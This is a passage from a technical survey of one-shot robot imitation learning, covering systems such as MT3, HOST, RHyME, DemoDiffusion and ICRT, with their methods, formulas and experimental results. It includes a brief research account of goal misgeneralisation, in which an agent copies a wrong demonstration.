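*E* is the expert's score, and the *A* terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, for the first half only, or not at all. If the expert scores 20, an agent that follows the expert but doesn't remember scores 20, 10 and 0, which gives 0.75. An agent that also remembers scores 20, 20 and 0, which gives 1. The range of worlds widens when this measure is high and narrows when it is low. Agents that trained on the hardest worlds from the start, or on a random mixture, did much worse in complex worlds.

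When the researchers trained the agent without the curriculum in a simple four-sphere world, it learned first to follow the expert bot, then to remember, and finally to do without the bot. It tried the spheres in different orders until it found the right one, then repeated the cycle more efficiently than the bot. Its measured reliance on the bot fell towards zero while its score kept rising, because it had found a better way to earn points than following.

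### Remembering the expert, right or wrong

In the recall test, the expert was present for 900 steps and then absent for nine more periods of 900 steps each. The agent kept scoring well for several of those periods, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. An agent trained without expert dropout failed as soon as the expert left.

Bhoopchand and colleagues repeated the test with a human expert. A team member who knew the correct order played each test task, and the researchers replayed the recording as the second player. The agent followed and remembered these demonstrations too, although it had trained only with bots. This is encouraging, but it shows little about people in general because the only human player was a member of the team.

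A further experiment used a method from research on animals. The expert demonstrated the cycle in one of two directions, which earn the same points. Across 1,000 trials, every cycle the agent completed went in the demonstrated direction, so it had learned the order from the expert rather than working it out alone. It also copied the expert's arbitrary choice of direction, much as the block-stacking network copied the order of steps.

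The researchers then had the bot demonstrate a wrong order. The agent followed the bot and, after the bot had gone, kept repeating the wrong order and losing points. They illustrate this with one episode and don't say how often it happens. They classify it as goal misgeneralisation, in which a system that did well in training pursues the wrong goal in new circumstances. Every expert in training had been nearly perfect, so "visit the spheres in the rewarded order" and "do what the other player does" had always led to the same behaviour. They suggest training with unreliable experts, and with experts who have different goals, so that agents learn whom to copy.

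The agent in Montezuma's Revenge could improve on its demonstrator because the game kept awarding points throughout its practice. A poor route in the recording would have done limited harm, but the recording also couldn't have given the agent any goal other than points. In the sphere world, the agent's weights no longer change during the test, and it gets the order to follow from the demonstration. The demonstration therefore carries some information about the goal, within a family of tasks the designers chose, but any error in it goes uncorrected.

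Even with a correct demonstration, it isn't clear what the agent remembers. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that it may have memorised a path across the landscape instead of the order of the spheres. The spheres stay in place throughout each episode, so training never penalises an agent for remembering the path. They propose testing this by moving the spheres when the expert disappears while keeping the order the same, but they didn't run the test.

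## A thousand robot tasks, each shown once

A robot can reuse a recorded motion after an object has moved, as long as it can shift and turn the motion to match. Edward Johns's group at Imperial College London has built several systems on this idea. The robot works out how far the object has shifted and turned since the demonstration, brings its gripper to the same position relative to the object, and replays the recorded motion from there. By 2025 the group had used this method to teach one robot arm 1,000 tasks with a single demonstration each.

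### Moving the motion with the object

*Coarse-to-Fine Imitation Learning* (Johns, 2021) divides a manipulation task into an approach and an interaction. The gripper's exact motion matters only once it starts to handle the object. Before that, it moves through empty air and only has to reach the pose (position and orientation) where the interaction begins, which Johns calls the "bottleneck". The person demonstrates only the interaction, and the robot moves to the bottleneck by itself in a straight line.

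Vitiello, Dreczkowski and Johns (2023), in *One-Shot Imitation Learning: A Pose Estimation Perspective*, write down how to find the bottleneck again after the object has moved. Let *T*_O be the pose of the object and *T*_E the pose of the gripper, each as a matrix that combines a rotation and a shift. Then

$$T_E^{\text{test}} = T_\delta\, T_E^{\text{demo}}, \qquad T_\delta = T_O^{\text{test}} \left(T_O^{\text{demo}}\right)^{-1}$$

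*T*_δ is the movement that would take the object from its old pose to its new one. If the gripper's pose is moved in the same way, it stays the same relative to the object.

Here is an example on a flat table, with positions in centimetres from the robot's base. During the demonstration, a mug stands at (40, 20) with its handle to the right. The gripper starts at (50, 20), facing the handle, and moves 6 cm towards it. Later the mug stands at (60, 50), turned 90° anticlockwise. A 90° turn about the base takes any point (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*), so it would take the mug to (−20, 40). A further shift of (80, 10) brings it to (60, 50). *T*_δ is this turn followed by this shift. It moves the gripper's starting point first to (−20, 50) and then to (60, 60), which is again 10 cm from the mug on the handle's side. The robot then replays the recorded velocities relative to the gripper's own orientation.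 Moving forward 6 cm now takes the gripper to (60, 54), 4 cm from the centre of the mug, as in the demonstration.

The replay cannot correct a bad start. Suppose the robot estimates the shift correctly but estimates the turn as 92°. The gripper then starts at about (58.3, 59.3), almost 2 cm off, because the 2° error acts over the 54 cm between the base and the gripper's original position. Vitiello and colleagues measured the effect of such errors by deliberately misplacing the gripper before about 1,500 replays of ten household tasks. They estimate that an error of about 2° or 2 cm in the object's pose reduces average success to around 50%.

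### Finding the object again

The 2021 system learns to locate each new object after the demonstration. The robot moves a camera on its wrist around the object and takes pictures from many positions. It calculates from its joint positions where the camera is relative to the bottleneck, so every picture is labeled automatically. One network learns to estimate the bottleneck from a distance, and a second makes a final correction close to the object. Unlike meta-learning, this procedure needs no earlier training on similar tasks. However, the robot has to collect new pictures for every task, and if the demonstration moved the object, somebody may have to put it back first.

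DOME (Demonstrate Once, Imitate Immediately), which the group published in 2022, removed this extra data collection. It uses visual servoing, moving the gripper until the camera's view matches a stored one. Vitiello and colleagues point out that DOME depends on a wrist camera with a clear view of the object, and a held plate or spatula can block that view.

Their own version uses a depth camera on the robot's head to take one picture before the demonstration and one before the new attempt. A pose estimator calculates *T*_δ from the pair. The researchers compared eight estimators with DOME on the ten tasks, with ten trials per task. The best estimator, a network trained on simulated objects to predict rotation about the vertical axis, succeeded in 78% of trials, compared with 56% for DOME. Both grasped a can every time, but the new method put a plate into the dish rack in 7 of 10 trials and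 DOME never did. The new method succeeded in only 2 of 10 trials with a plug and socket, which left little room for error. The further the object stood from its position in the demonstration, the less often the method succeeded, because an object looks different to the camera from another angle.

### Choosing a demonstration to replay

With many tasks in memory, the robot also has to choose which recording to use. Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, add this step in a system called Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer, or MT3. Suppose a person types "place mug on coaster":

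1. MT3 finds the coaster in the camera image by its name and cuts it out as a cloud of 3D points.
2. It keeps only the stored demonstrations labelled with the same skill, "place mug on coaster".
3. A network turns each coaster's point cloud into a list of numbers that reflects its shape and pose. MT3 selects the demonstration whose list is most similar to the current one.
4. It estimates *T*_δ between the two coasters and moves the gripper to the corresponding starting pose.
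5. It replays the recorded motion.

Adding a task requires storing another recording but not retraining any network. MT3 treats a new coaster as if it were the one in the selected demonstration.

The selection in step 3 is a compromise between matching the object's shape and matching its angle. A very different angle makes *T*_δ harder to estimate, and if the shape is different, the recorded motion may not suit the new object. As the researchers added more objects per skill, MT3 therefore got worse at the objects it had demonstrations for and better at new ones.

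### Comparison with behavioural cloning

Dreczkowski and colleagues ran 3,450 trials on a real robot to find out where MT3's advantage comes from. They compared it with MT-ACT+, a behavioural cloning network that learns the whole movement, and with three hybrids that split the movement into approach and interaction but use cloning for one or both parts. All five received a written instruction and the target object's point cloud.

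In the first experiment, the number of demonstrations per task ranged from 1 to 50, with 12 tasks for training and 8 more with new objects. With three demonstrations per task, MT3 did better than every other method did with 50, on both familiar and new objects. Each success rate comes from only 36 or 24 trials, so a rate near 50% could be off by 15 to 20 percentage points, but MT3 did best at every number of demonstrations.

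Some of the benefit came from splitting the movement. The hybrid that used cloning for both parts outperformed MT-ACT+, which had the same network design but didn't split the movement. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, the four methods that split the movement needed roughly a tenth as much data as MT-ACT+. MT-ACT+ had to learn from the examples that the path to the object is unimportant, even though the researchers had given it 1,000 simulated approach paths for each demonstration.

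That advantage shrinks with more data. Between 10 and 50 demonstrations, MT-ACT+ improved faster than the split methods, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake them eventually. MT-ACT+ also benefited from variety, doing about as well with 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks as with 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks. MT3 replays one recording at a time and cannot combine what several of them show. The comparison doesn't cover large robot models already trained on other robots' data.

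### A thousand tasks in 17 hours

For the large test, the team recorded 1,000 demonstrations in 17 hours, about one a minute. Each task was a particular skill with a particular object, so placing a plate on a coaster counted as ten tasks, one for each of ten plates, and placing a mug on a coaster counted as seven. The tasks covered 534 skills and 402 objects. MT3 therefore often had several demonstrations of a skill to choose from, but only one with the exact object.

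The researchers tested each task twice, moving the object, turning it by up to 45°, and placing 5 to 20 other objects on the table. They tested 100 more tasks the same way, using new objects of familiar kinds.

| | Tasks | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from the demonstrations | 1,000 | 2,000 | 78.25% |
| New objects | 100 | 200 | 68% |

Wiping, stirring, placing and grasping all succeeded more than 80% of the time, since an error of a centimetre rarely matters in these tasks. Tasks that needed millimetre precision, such as inserting a plug, often failed. Folding cloth also failed often, as the right movement depends on how the material responds.

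An evaluator found that, with familiar objects, wrong pose estimates caused 23.9% of failures, retrieving the wrong demonstration caused 22.3%, and errors in cutting out the object caused 19.5%. Another 20.2% came from tasks in which the robot was already holding something. MT3 assumes that a held object sits in the gripper exactly as it did in the demonstration, so if a spoon has slipped by a centimetre, the whole motion is off by a centimetre. The next section covers HOST, whose developers also criticise fixed grasps.

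### What a person decides before the robot moves

Vitiello and colleagues describe a setting with no prior knowledge of the task or object, where they argue that the best imitation is to reproduce the gripper's alignment with the object throughout the motion. This is a strong assumption about what the demonstrator cared about, because it requires one relevant object, a fixed spatial relation to that object, and a motion worth repeating.

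In the mug example, a person makes most of these choices. Taking the mug from the shelf and putting it on the coaster are two tasks for MT3, each with its own recording. The second recording begins with the gripper already holding the mug near the coaster. Its instruction names the coaster as the target, so MT3 measures everything relative to the coaster. If someone moves the coaster to the far end of the table, the robot puts the mug there.

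This makes the robot interpret the demonstration as "put the mug on the coaster". It cannot learn "put the mug at this spot" from the same recording, because the calculation doesn't use the spot on the table. The demonstration also doesn't determine whether the task applies to "the mug" or "any cup". MT3 uses the shape of the coaster but not the shape of whatever is in the gripper, so it would carry out the same motion if somebody handed it the teacup with the same instruction. If the coaster were missing, MT3 would have nothing to align with, whereas a robot that recognized the danger at the shelf edge could still move the mug to safety.

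The fixed relation can preserve details that are irrelevant to the task. If someone turns a square coaster by 30° and the robot detects the turn, it will also turn the mug's handle by 30°. If the demonstrator lifted the mug over a sugar bowl during the recorded part, the robot will make the same detour even after the bowl is gone. MT3's interaction copies the demonstrator's route exactly, including its speed, whereas the route had almost no effect on the arm in the block-stacking network.

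Dreczkowski and colleagues are open about this division of labour. They explain that the language filter separates the specification of the task from its execution, so the policy only has to reproduce the recording it receives. The 78% therefore measures how well MT3 adapts a motion to a moved object when a person has already said what to do. (Instant Policy, another system from the group, gives the demonstration to a trained network instead of replaying it.)

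Vitiello and colleagues also note that their formula cannot handle tasks in which the robot pushes one loose object towards another. The motion has to depend on both objects, and they call such tasks "fundamentally ambiguous with only a single demonstration".

### Letting software choose the object

In *Annotation-Free One-Shot Imitation Learning for Multi-Step Manipulation Tasks*, Wichitwechkarn, Williams and colleagues (2025) use Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model from Google that interprets images and text, to make some of the choices otherwise left to a person. The model receives the video of one complete demonstration and the gripper's width over time. It divides the recording into steps, names the object that each step refers to and selects the image the robot should align its camera with. For each step in turn, the robot aligns its camera and then replays that part of the demonstration.

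One of the test tasks was to put a cup on a coaster and a tea bag in the cup. The robot succeeded in 9 of 10 trials of this task, and in 82.5% of trials across four such tasks. Two methods gave the same Gemini model ten demonstrations as lists of coordinates and asked it to produce the robot's path directly, and neither ever succeeded.

In this system, the model's background knowledge about cups and coasters can influence which object the robot measures from. This is closer to interpreting a demonstration than anything in MT3. But the experiments didn't test whether Gemini chooses correctly when a recording fits several tasks. In another of the four tasks, the demonstrator put a green toy strawberry in a green bucket and a red one in a red bucket. The robot can repeat those steps in order without inferring that the colours should match.

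Naming the right object is sometimes not enough, because only part of it matters. Dreczkowski and colleagues report that their pose estimator sometimes missed the spout of a kettle and got the kettle's orientation wrong by 180°. When the robot had to swipe a card, it aligned itself with the overall shape of a cash register instead of the card slot. TReF-6 addresses this by inferring a task-relevant frame from the demonstration, which is the point and directions from which to measure the motion. FUNCTO compares tools by their function, so a differently shaped tool can do the same job.

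*ManiLong-Shot* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) both searches for relevant parts and divides the task into steps. The system splits a long task wherever the robot begins or ends a physical interaction, using either a vision-language model or fixed rules about the robot's state. For each step, a network predicts which regions matter to the interaction, finds the matching regions in the new scene and calculates a target pose for the gripper. After training on 10 short simulated tasks, the system attempted 20 unseen long ones from one demonstration each and succeeded 22.8% more often than the best earlier method. This is a relative gain. For example, a rise from 25% to about 31% would be a gain of this size.

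### Following a surface instead of a path

*From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Li and Brock, 2026) drops the assumption that the recorded motion is worth repeating. When a person turns a key by 120°, the angle is specific to that lock, but turning the key until something gives or stops it carries over to other locks. Li and Brock therefore convert the parts of a demonstration that involve contact into movements along a plane, along a line or around an axis. Each movement ends when the robot makes or loses contact, regardless of the distance or angle covered.

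A recording often fits more than one of these descriptions. A gripper that moves in a straight line might be pulling a drawer along its rails or sliding a box across a table. To tell which, the robot repeats the motion and pushes sideways halfway through. It classifies the motion as movement along a line if rails block the push, or as movement on a plane if the object moves sideways. The robot can learn from such tests how an object can move, but not what the person giving the demonstration wanted.

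Li and Brock compared their method with trajectory transfer, the calculation behind MT3, on three insertion puzzles. The robot had to guide a part past internal pins, and each puzzle required different rotations. It received one demonstration, on the first puzzle.

| Puzzles completed | First puzzle | Second puzzle | Third puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory transfer | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
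| Following contact | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Trajectory transfer got the part into the top of the new boards in 15 of 20 trials, so it mostly found the right place and then made the wrong turns. Four behavioural cloning and retrieval methods with 30 demonstrations completed none of the puzzles.

These results required more preparation than "one demonstration" suggests. The researchers put textured stickers on objects to help the camera and adjusted force limits by hand for different mechanisms. A policy learned from one door lock failed on a second lock in all 20 trials, then succeeded in 15 of 20 after one human correction and in all 20 after another. The method also assumes that the demonstrator doesn't care about the shape of a movement as long as the contacts are right. Li and Brock note that it would fail at writing or drawing, where the shape is the goal.

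In an assembly test, the robot learned from one demonstration to insert a part into a board with several holes. When given a new, oval part, it went to the same hole, where the part didn't fit, and failed in all 10 trials. The demonstration could have meant either "put the part in this hole" or "put the part in the hole that fits", and the robot had followed the first meaning. It succeeded in 3 of 10 trials after a person guided it to the oval hole, and in 9 of 10 after a further demonstration of how to grip the oval part.

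## How HOST follows a single human video

A network can ignore a demonstration it receives as input. Suppose every training scene with a window comes from the task of closing it. The network can then predict the right movements from the robot's camera image alone, so it does not have to learn to use the demonstration. In *One-shot Visual Imitation via Attributed Waypoints and Demonstration Augmentation*, Chang and Gupta (2023) call this error "mis-fitting" to the task context. In *HOST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent it by changing what the network has to predict, so that the network does badly in training unless it uses the video.

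### Acting on the scene instead of the demonstration

Chang and Gupta found the error when they trained Dasari and Gupta's transformer on Meta-world, a collection of 50 simulated tasks, and held out four for testing. One of the training tasks was closing a window. When a new demonstration showed an arm opening the window, the transformer tried to close the window, which was already closed.

The transformer also did poorly on new pairings of object and bin. It scored 88% on familiar pairings but succeeded in only 10% of trials on two of the 16 pairings that Chang and Gupta withheld from training. All 16 tasks take place in the same scene, so mis-fitting can't explain this drop. The network also receives images of its own recent movements, and it seems to have relied on them too much. It needed about twelve steps to reach an object, but when the researchers steered one step towards the correct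 object, it reached that object in 58% of trials instead of 12%. Steering one step towards a wrong object raised the rate of reaching the wrong one from 27% to 50%.

HOST uses a network to decide what to do and hand-written routines to move the arm. The network takes the demonstration and one image of the new scene, and outputs a series of waypoints, each with a position and a yes-or-no value for whether the gripper is holding something. If the gripper is empty at one waypoint and holding something at the next, a routine grasps an object near the first and carries it to the second.

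To counter mis-fitting, Chang and Gupta create training examples in which the scene no longer gives the task away. They blend a still image from a second demonstration, *ṽ*₀, into every frame *v*ₜ of the first, and blend the two starting images of the robot's scene, *o* and *õ*, in the same proportion:

$$v'_t = \alpha v_t + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde v_0, \qquad o' = \alpha o + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde o$$

The network still has to predict the path from the first recording. The scene might now show an arm pressing a button with a faint window overlaid, so the network has to follow the arm to tell which object matters. The researchers also add recordings of the arm moving through random points in empty space.

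| Method | Object-and-bin tasks | Meta-world |
|---|---|---|
| Dasari and Gupta's transformer | 10% | 28% |
| Waypoints only | 98% | 8% |
| Waypoints and both kinds of extra examples | 100% | 48% |

Waypoints alone nearly solve the bin tasks, but on Meta-world they do worse than the transformer until the extra examples remove the correlation between scene and task. The 48% average covers only four tasks, two of which closely resemble training tasks. On the other two, which include opening the window, the system succeeded in 30% of trials.

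Other systems also struggled with entirely new tasks. MOSAIC (2022), the system from *Towards More Generalizable One-shot Visual Imitation Learning*, averaged 4% across six tasks when the tested task was left out of its training, and Chang and Gupta's system averaged 7%. BC-Z (2022) and Vid2Robot (2024) used more data. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, report 18,700 human and 25,900 robot clips for BC-Z, and 10,000 human and 100,000 robot clips for Vid2Robot. Vid2Robot uses attention to connect the human video to the robot's actions, and an additional loss to bring matching moments of human and robot videos closer together. According to Chen and colleagues, systems of this kind still did worse than robots given written instructions, and much worse than robots trained on the specific task.

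### Matching two recordings by progress

Chen and colleagues think timing is a large part of the problem. In ordinary training, the network predicts what the robot did over a fixed number of steps, and the human video doesn't affect which steps those are. The person and the robot also work at different speeds, so at any given time the two recordings may show different stages of the task. HOST therefore matches them by progress through the task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

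An image network turns each frame into 128 numbers, which should be similar for frames from the same stage. Let *c*(*i*, *j*) be the cost of matching video frame *i* with robot frame *j*, which is low when their numbers are similar. A procedure called dynamic time warping then finds the cheapest way to match the recordings without ever going backwards in either:

$$R(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{R(i-1,j-1),\; R(i-1,j),\; R(i,j-1)\}$$

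*R*(*i*, *j*) is the lowest total cost up to that pair of frames. HOST uses a smooth version of the minimum, which makes it possible to train the image network through this calculation.

Suppose the video has three frames (reach, grasp, carry) and the robot recording has four (reach, reach, grasp, carry). Matching two frames adds a penalty of 0 if they belong to the same stage and 1 if they don't. The match with the lowest total penalty, 0, pairs both of the robot's reaching frames with the first video frame. Matching by clock time would wrongly pair the robot's second frame with the grasp, because that frame comes a third of the way through the recording and the grasp is the video frame closest to that point.

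This doesn't require anyone to label the stages. An additional loss matches each frame to the other recording and back, and penalises the image network if the return match isn't the original frame. Checked against events that people had marked by hand, this method had an average error of 0.006 on the progress scale, compared with 0.079 for matching by clock time.

### Letting the video set the target

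HOST uses these matches to decide what the network has to predict. Let *v*(*t*) be the video frame that matches robot step *t*, and *r*(*k*) the robot step that matches video frame *k*. The target consists of the robot steps

$$t_i = r\big(v(t) + i\big), \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, H-1$$

HOST finds the robot's current place in the video, takes the next *H* frames (*H* = 32), and looks up the robot steps that match them.

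For example, suppose a robot has just gripped the mug at step 120, which matches frame 40 of the video, and then takes three steps for every video frame. The five frames starting at frame 40 give a target of steps 120, 123, 126, 129 and 132. If another person had lifted the mug twice as fast, the target would be steps 120, 126, 132, 138 and 144. An ordinary target would be steps 120 to 124 in both cases, so a network could learn to predict it without the video. HOST's target depends on what happens next in the video, so the network has to use the video to predict it.

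This change only forces the network to use the video's pace and current stage. The robot recording still comes from a training task, and the network might recognise that task from the scene or the instruction. Experiments are needed to test whether the change helps with new tasks.

### From the video to the robot's own images

The matching procedure serves only to prepare the training data. During a new task, the robot works through the video in windows of 192 frames, which HOST thins out to 24. The network also receives the current images from three cameras, the positions of the arms and a written instruction. It then produces three outputs, each based on those before it:

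1. The robot's current position in the window, as a number *p* between 0 and 1.
2. Four predictions of what the robot's own cameras will record as the task continues.
3. A series of 32 commands for reaching the predicted states.

In the mug example, the network would first recognise that the robot has reached the grasp. It would then generate images of the robot's gripper carrying the mug to the coaster's new position, and work out the motor commands from those images. The last step resembles an inverse dynamics model, except that the later images are predictions. Because these images show the gripper rather than a human hand, the network doesn't have to translate finger movements directly into commands.

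Each output begins as random noise, which the network removes in 10 or 20 steps. In training, it receives a mixture of the correct output *y* and noise ε, and learns to predict the difference between them:

$$y_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,y + \sigma\epsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{position}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{images}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{commands}}$$

Here σ sets the amount of noise, and each part of the loss is the squared error in predicting ε − *y*. The part of the network that predicts images starts from Wan2.2, a video-generation model with five billion parameters, so its initial weights encode some information about how scenes change.

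After the robot has carried out all 32 commands, the window moves. If the window started at frame *w* and has *L* frames, the robot is at frame *q* = *w* + *pL* of the whole video, and the next window starts at *q* − *L*/2. With *w* = 100, *L* = 192 and *p* = 0.75, the robot is at frame 244 and the next window starts at frame 148. The starting point never moves backwards, so if the mug slips, the robot can return to an earlier stage within the window but not to one before it. HOST receives no images from earlier cycles, so it can't rely on its recent movements as Dasari and Gupta's transformer did.

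### Training on robots first and people second

Because human videos paired with robot recordings are scarce, HOST first trains on pairs of robot recordings, as in block stacking. This stage uses 193,462 recordings from 229 tasks. The second stage adds 5,847 human videos, each paired with robot recordings of the same task.

Training on the second stage alone gave poor results. Success on new tasks kept rising as Chen and colleagues added more first-stage robot recordings while keeping the human videos the same. Much of the ability to follow a human video therefore comes from practice at following other robots.

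### Results on new tasks

Chen and colleagues tested HOST on a two-armed robot with simple grippers. They chose 50 tasks that required skills absent from the training data and ran 20 trials of each, with objects in random positions. People judged whether each trial succeeded. The researchers report that HOST acquired a usable skill for each task.

The headline figure of 62% comes from the subset of tasks on which the team compared HOST with other methods, not from all 50. The paper gives HOST's lead as "43%" over the best rival video method and "45%" over the best model working from instructions alone. These are percentage points, so the rivals scored about 19% and 17%.

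| Method | Teaching for each new task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| HOST | One human video and an instruction | 62% |
| Best rival video method | One human video | about 19% |
| Best model without further training | An instruction | about 17% |
| Best fine-tuned model (Wall-OSS) | 50 teleoperated demonstrations | 56% |

The leads of more than 40 points are too large to be due to chance, but the 6-point lead over fine-tuning is less certain. If the subset contained ten tasks, each figure would come from 200 trials, and a 6-point gap could easily be due to chance. The fine-tuned models also improved with more demonstrations, so they might overtake HOST with more than 50. Even so, matching them with one human video would be impressive, because recording the video takes about 29 seconds, while collecting 50 demonstrations and fine-tuning takes at least four hours per task.

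Fine-tuning on a new task also damaged old skills. On seven training tasks, Wall-OSS kept only 43% of its earlier performance, and two other models kept 20% and 22%. HOST kept practically all of its performance, as expected, since its weights don't change.

Changes in the surroundings had little effect on HOST's performance, which fell by 1 percentage point under different lighting, 4 with unfamiliar objects and 6 in a different scene. It fell by 9 when a person moved an object during the task, so HOST can often recover from an interruption.

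### Finding the place in the video

Chen and colleagues also tested simpler versions of HOST on the same subset of tasks. The first comparison varies how the network uses the video.

| Use of the video | Success |
|---|---|
| Whole video as input | 21% |
| Window chosen by clock time | 29% |
| Window chosen by progress | 45% |
| Window chosen by progress, target set by the video | 62% |

The first version has all the information in the video but scores only about 4 points more than the best model with no video. Choosing the right window adds 24 points, and setting the target from the video adds another 17. The gain from the window fits Bao and colleagues' result, in which short clips helped a robot much more than the whole video did. The last row is the best evidence that HOST's new target helps with tasks outside the training data.

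The second comparison keeps that target and varies how the network gets from the video to commands.

| Steps before the commands | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Locating the current stage | 43% |
| Locating the stage, with images predicted alongside the commands | 55% |
| Locating the stage, then predicting images, then deriving commands | 62% |

Predicting images helps even when the commands don't depend on them, perhaps because it teaches the network how the scene changes. Making the commands depend on the predicted images adds another 7 points. The gains in the two tables overlap, so adding them together would count some of the improvement twice.

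All of these results come from one type of robot and from HOST's developers, who also built the versions of the rival video methods that they tested. Vid2Robot's code isn't public, so they wrote their own version of its way of using the video and put it into HOST's network. They did the same with Chang and Gupta's method. Using one network for all three methods makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but it doesn't test the original systems with their own training data, or with the hand-written routines that Chang and Gupta's method relied on.

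### Other ways to bridge two bodies

HOST needs some human videos paired with robot recordings. *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution* (Kedia, Dan and colleagues, 2024), from Cornell University, introduces RHyME, a method that builds such pairs from separate collections of human and robot videos. RHyME cuts a long robot recording into short segments, finds the most similar human clip for each, and joins the clips into an artificial human demonstration. The policy then trains with both the real robot video and the artificial human video as examples.

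People may use both hands where the robot uses one, or move much faster, so single frames often don't correspond. RHyME therefore compares whole clips with a measure called optimal transport. Each frame of the robot clip distributes its weight over the frames of the human clip, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest distribution:

$$d = \min_M \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} M_{ij}$$

*C*ᵢⱼ measures how different two frames are, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the weight moved from one to the other. Suppose the robot clip is "reach, grasp", the human clip is "reach, grasp, grasp", and *C*ᵢⱼ is 0 for frames from the same stage and 1 otherwise. Reaching has half of the robot clip's weight but only a third of the human clip's, so a sixth of the weight has to move from reaching to grasping, and *d* = 1/6. Unlike HOST's matching, this calculation ignores the order of the frames. Videos of opening and closing a drawer contain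 much the same images, and RHyME can distinguish them only because it describes each moment using eight neighbouring frames.

Kedia and colleagues report that RHyME completed about twice as many tasks as earlier methods when it followed new human videos. *Robot see, robot do* (DiPietro, 2025) gives the example of a person moving a mug from a counter to a sink. The robot draws on clips of similar actions, such as grasping a cup and lowering a utensil. But RHyME's test videos only combined familiar tasks in new ways. HOST's test tasks are more demanding because they require skills that were not in its training data.

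Park, Bharadhwaj and Tulsiani (2025), in *DemoDiffusion*, use the human hand's path more directly. They convert the position of the hand at each moment into a position for the gripper, which gives a rough path *â*. They then mix in random noise ε and let an existing robot model, π₀, remove it in view of the current camera images:

$$\tilde a = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\hat a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

With no noise, the robot replays the hand's path, and with only noise, it follows π₀ alone. An intermediate amount of noise lets π₀ correct the path while keeping its general shape. Across eight real tasks with ten trials each, this combination succeeded in 83.8% of trials, compared with 52.5% for the replayed path and 13.8% for π₀ alone. In the table-wiping task, the replayed path never succeeded, π₀ alone succeeded half the time, and the combination succeeded every time.

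The 83.8% comes from trials in which the objects stayed close to their positions in the demonstration, so it can't be compared with HOST's 62%. If somebody moved the coaster to the far end of the table, the hand's path would still lead to the coaster's old position. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the robot should move much as the person did. They also scored trials generously. In one task, the person dragged a basket to the right and the instruction said to do the same, but they counted a trial as a success if the robot dragged the basket to any side.

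### The procedure or the goal

HOST depends less on the demonstrator's exact movements. It succeeds with objects in random positions, so it can't be interpreting every video as "put the mug at this spot". Its performance drops only slightly with unfamiliar objects, which suggests that it can also apply a procedure to a substitute. But we can't tell from that test whether HOST interprets the object in the video as "the mug" or "any cup".

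HOST measures progress as a position in a recording, so the end of the video counts as 1 whether or not the person succeeded. If the person in the mug video had missed the coaster, HOST would have no separate way to represent that the mug should have landed on it. It might still put the mug on the coaster, because the robots in its training recordings completed their tasks, but that behavior would come from its training rather than the video.

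The matching also assumes that both recordings go through the same stages in the same order. Someone who moves a sugar bowl before picking up the mug may have needed the space or just been tidying up. HOST would presumably move the bowl first in either case. Chen and colleagues describe the robot as following "the demonstrated procedure", which is more accurate than saying it infers a goal.

The written instruction makes it harder still to tell what HOST gets from the video. "Put the mug on the coaster" rules out three of the four readings in the mug example before the video starts. Models given only an instruction scored low, but they may have understood the task and lacked the skill to do it. Chen and colleagues say that HOST can accept a video without an instruction, but the success rates come from runs with both. Runs with the video alone, or with an instruction that contradicts it, would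 show whether the video or the instruction determines the robot's goal.

HOST stores each video with its instruction and first image. When a new request arrives, it searches for a stored video with a similar instruction and first image, and requests a new video if none is similar enough. It doesn't request clarification of what a video means, however. Videos of tidying a mug away and rescuing it from the edge of a shelf could begin with identical images, so only the wording of the instructions would distinguish them in HOST's memory. Chen and colleagues list tasks with such subtle differences as a weakness of HOST.

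A harder test would remove the coaster and leave a folded napkin on the table. A robot that had learned that the coaster was there to protect the wood could use the napkin, even though the video doesn't show one. Chen and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar objects don't show whether HOST could do this, but Zhou and colleagues' benchmark tests other robot models on this kind of substitution.

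## Large robot models prompted with one demonstration

HOST's developers had to redesign what their network predicts so that it needed the human video to do well. In August 2026, two robotics companies announced large models that take a demonstration as a prompt, much as a chatbot can take a worked example. Generalist AI reports that its model, GEN-1.5, can do this although nobody trained it to. Skild AI trained its model, S1, on data in which only a demonstration specified the task. Earlier research systems help explain both approaches, because their developers published how they got a network to use its prompt.

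### Continuing a recording

A language model that receives a question, its answer and a second question will usually answer the second in the same style. *In-Context Imitation Learning via Next-Token Prediction* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a robot arm. Its model, the In-Context Robot Transformer (ICRT), takes a sequence that alternates between what the robot observed and what it did. The sequence starts with a complete teleoperated demonstration, including the commands, and continues with the robot's own attempt so far. The model then predicts the robot's next action.

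For training, they join several recordings of the same task, label the first one or more as the prompt, and measure errors only in the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t=k+1}^{L} \lVert g_\theta(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_t) - a_t \rVert_1$$

Here *s*ₜ is the robot's observation at step *t*, *a*ₜ is its action, *k* is the last step of the prompt, and *L* is the sequence length, 512 steps. In practice the network predicts 16 actions at a time.

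When the loss also covered the prompt, success on new tasks dropped from 79.2% to 22.5%. Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is the first recording in each sequence. Nothing comes before it, so the network can predict its actions only from the scene, and training on those actions teaches the network to do without a demonstration. Dasari and Gupta's transformer had learned a similar shortcut on the window tasks.

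The training scenes matter for the same reason. Many recordings in DROID, a public collection of robot data, show a table where only one task is possible. Fu and colleagues therefore recorded 1,098 demonstrations of 29 tasks in scenes that each allowed several tasks. A network trained only on these demonstrations succeeded 73.3% of the time, while one trained only on about 2,000 DROID recordings never succeeded. The DROID recordings also came from other places and showed other objects, so the number of tasks each scene allowed may not explain the whole difference.

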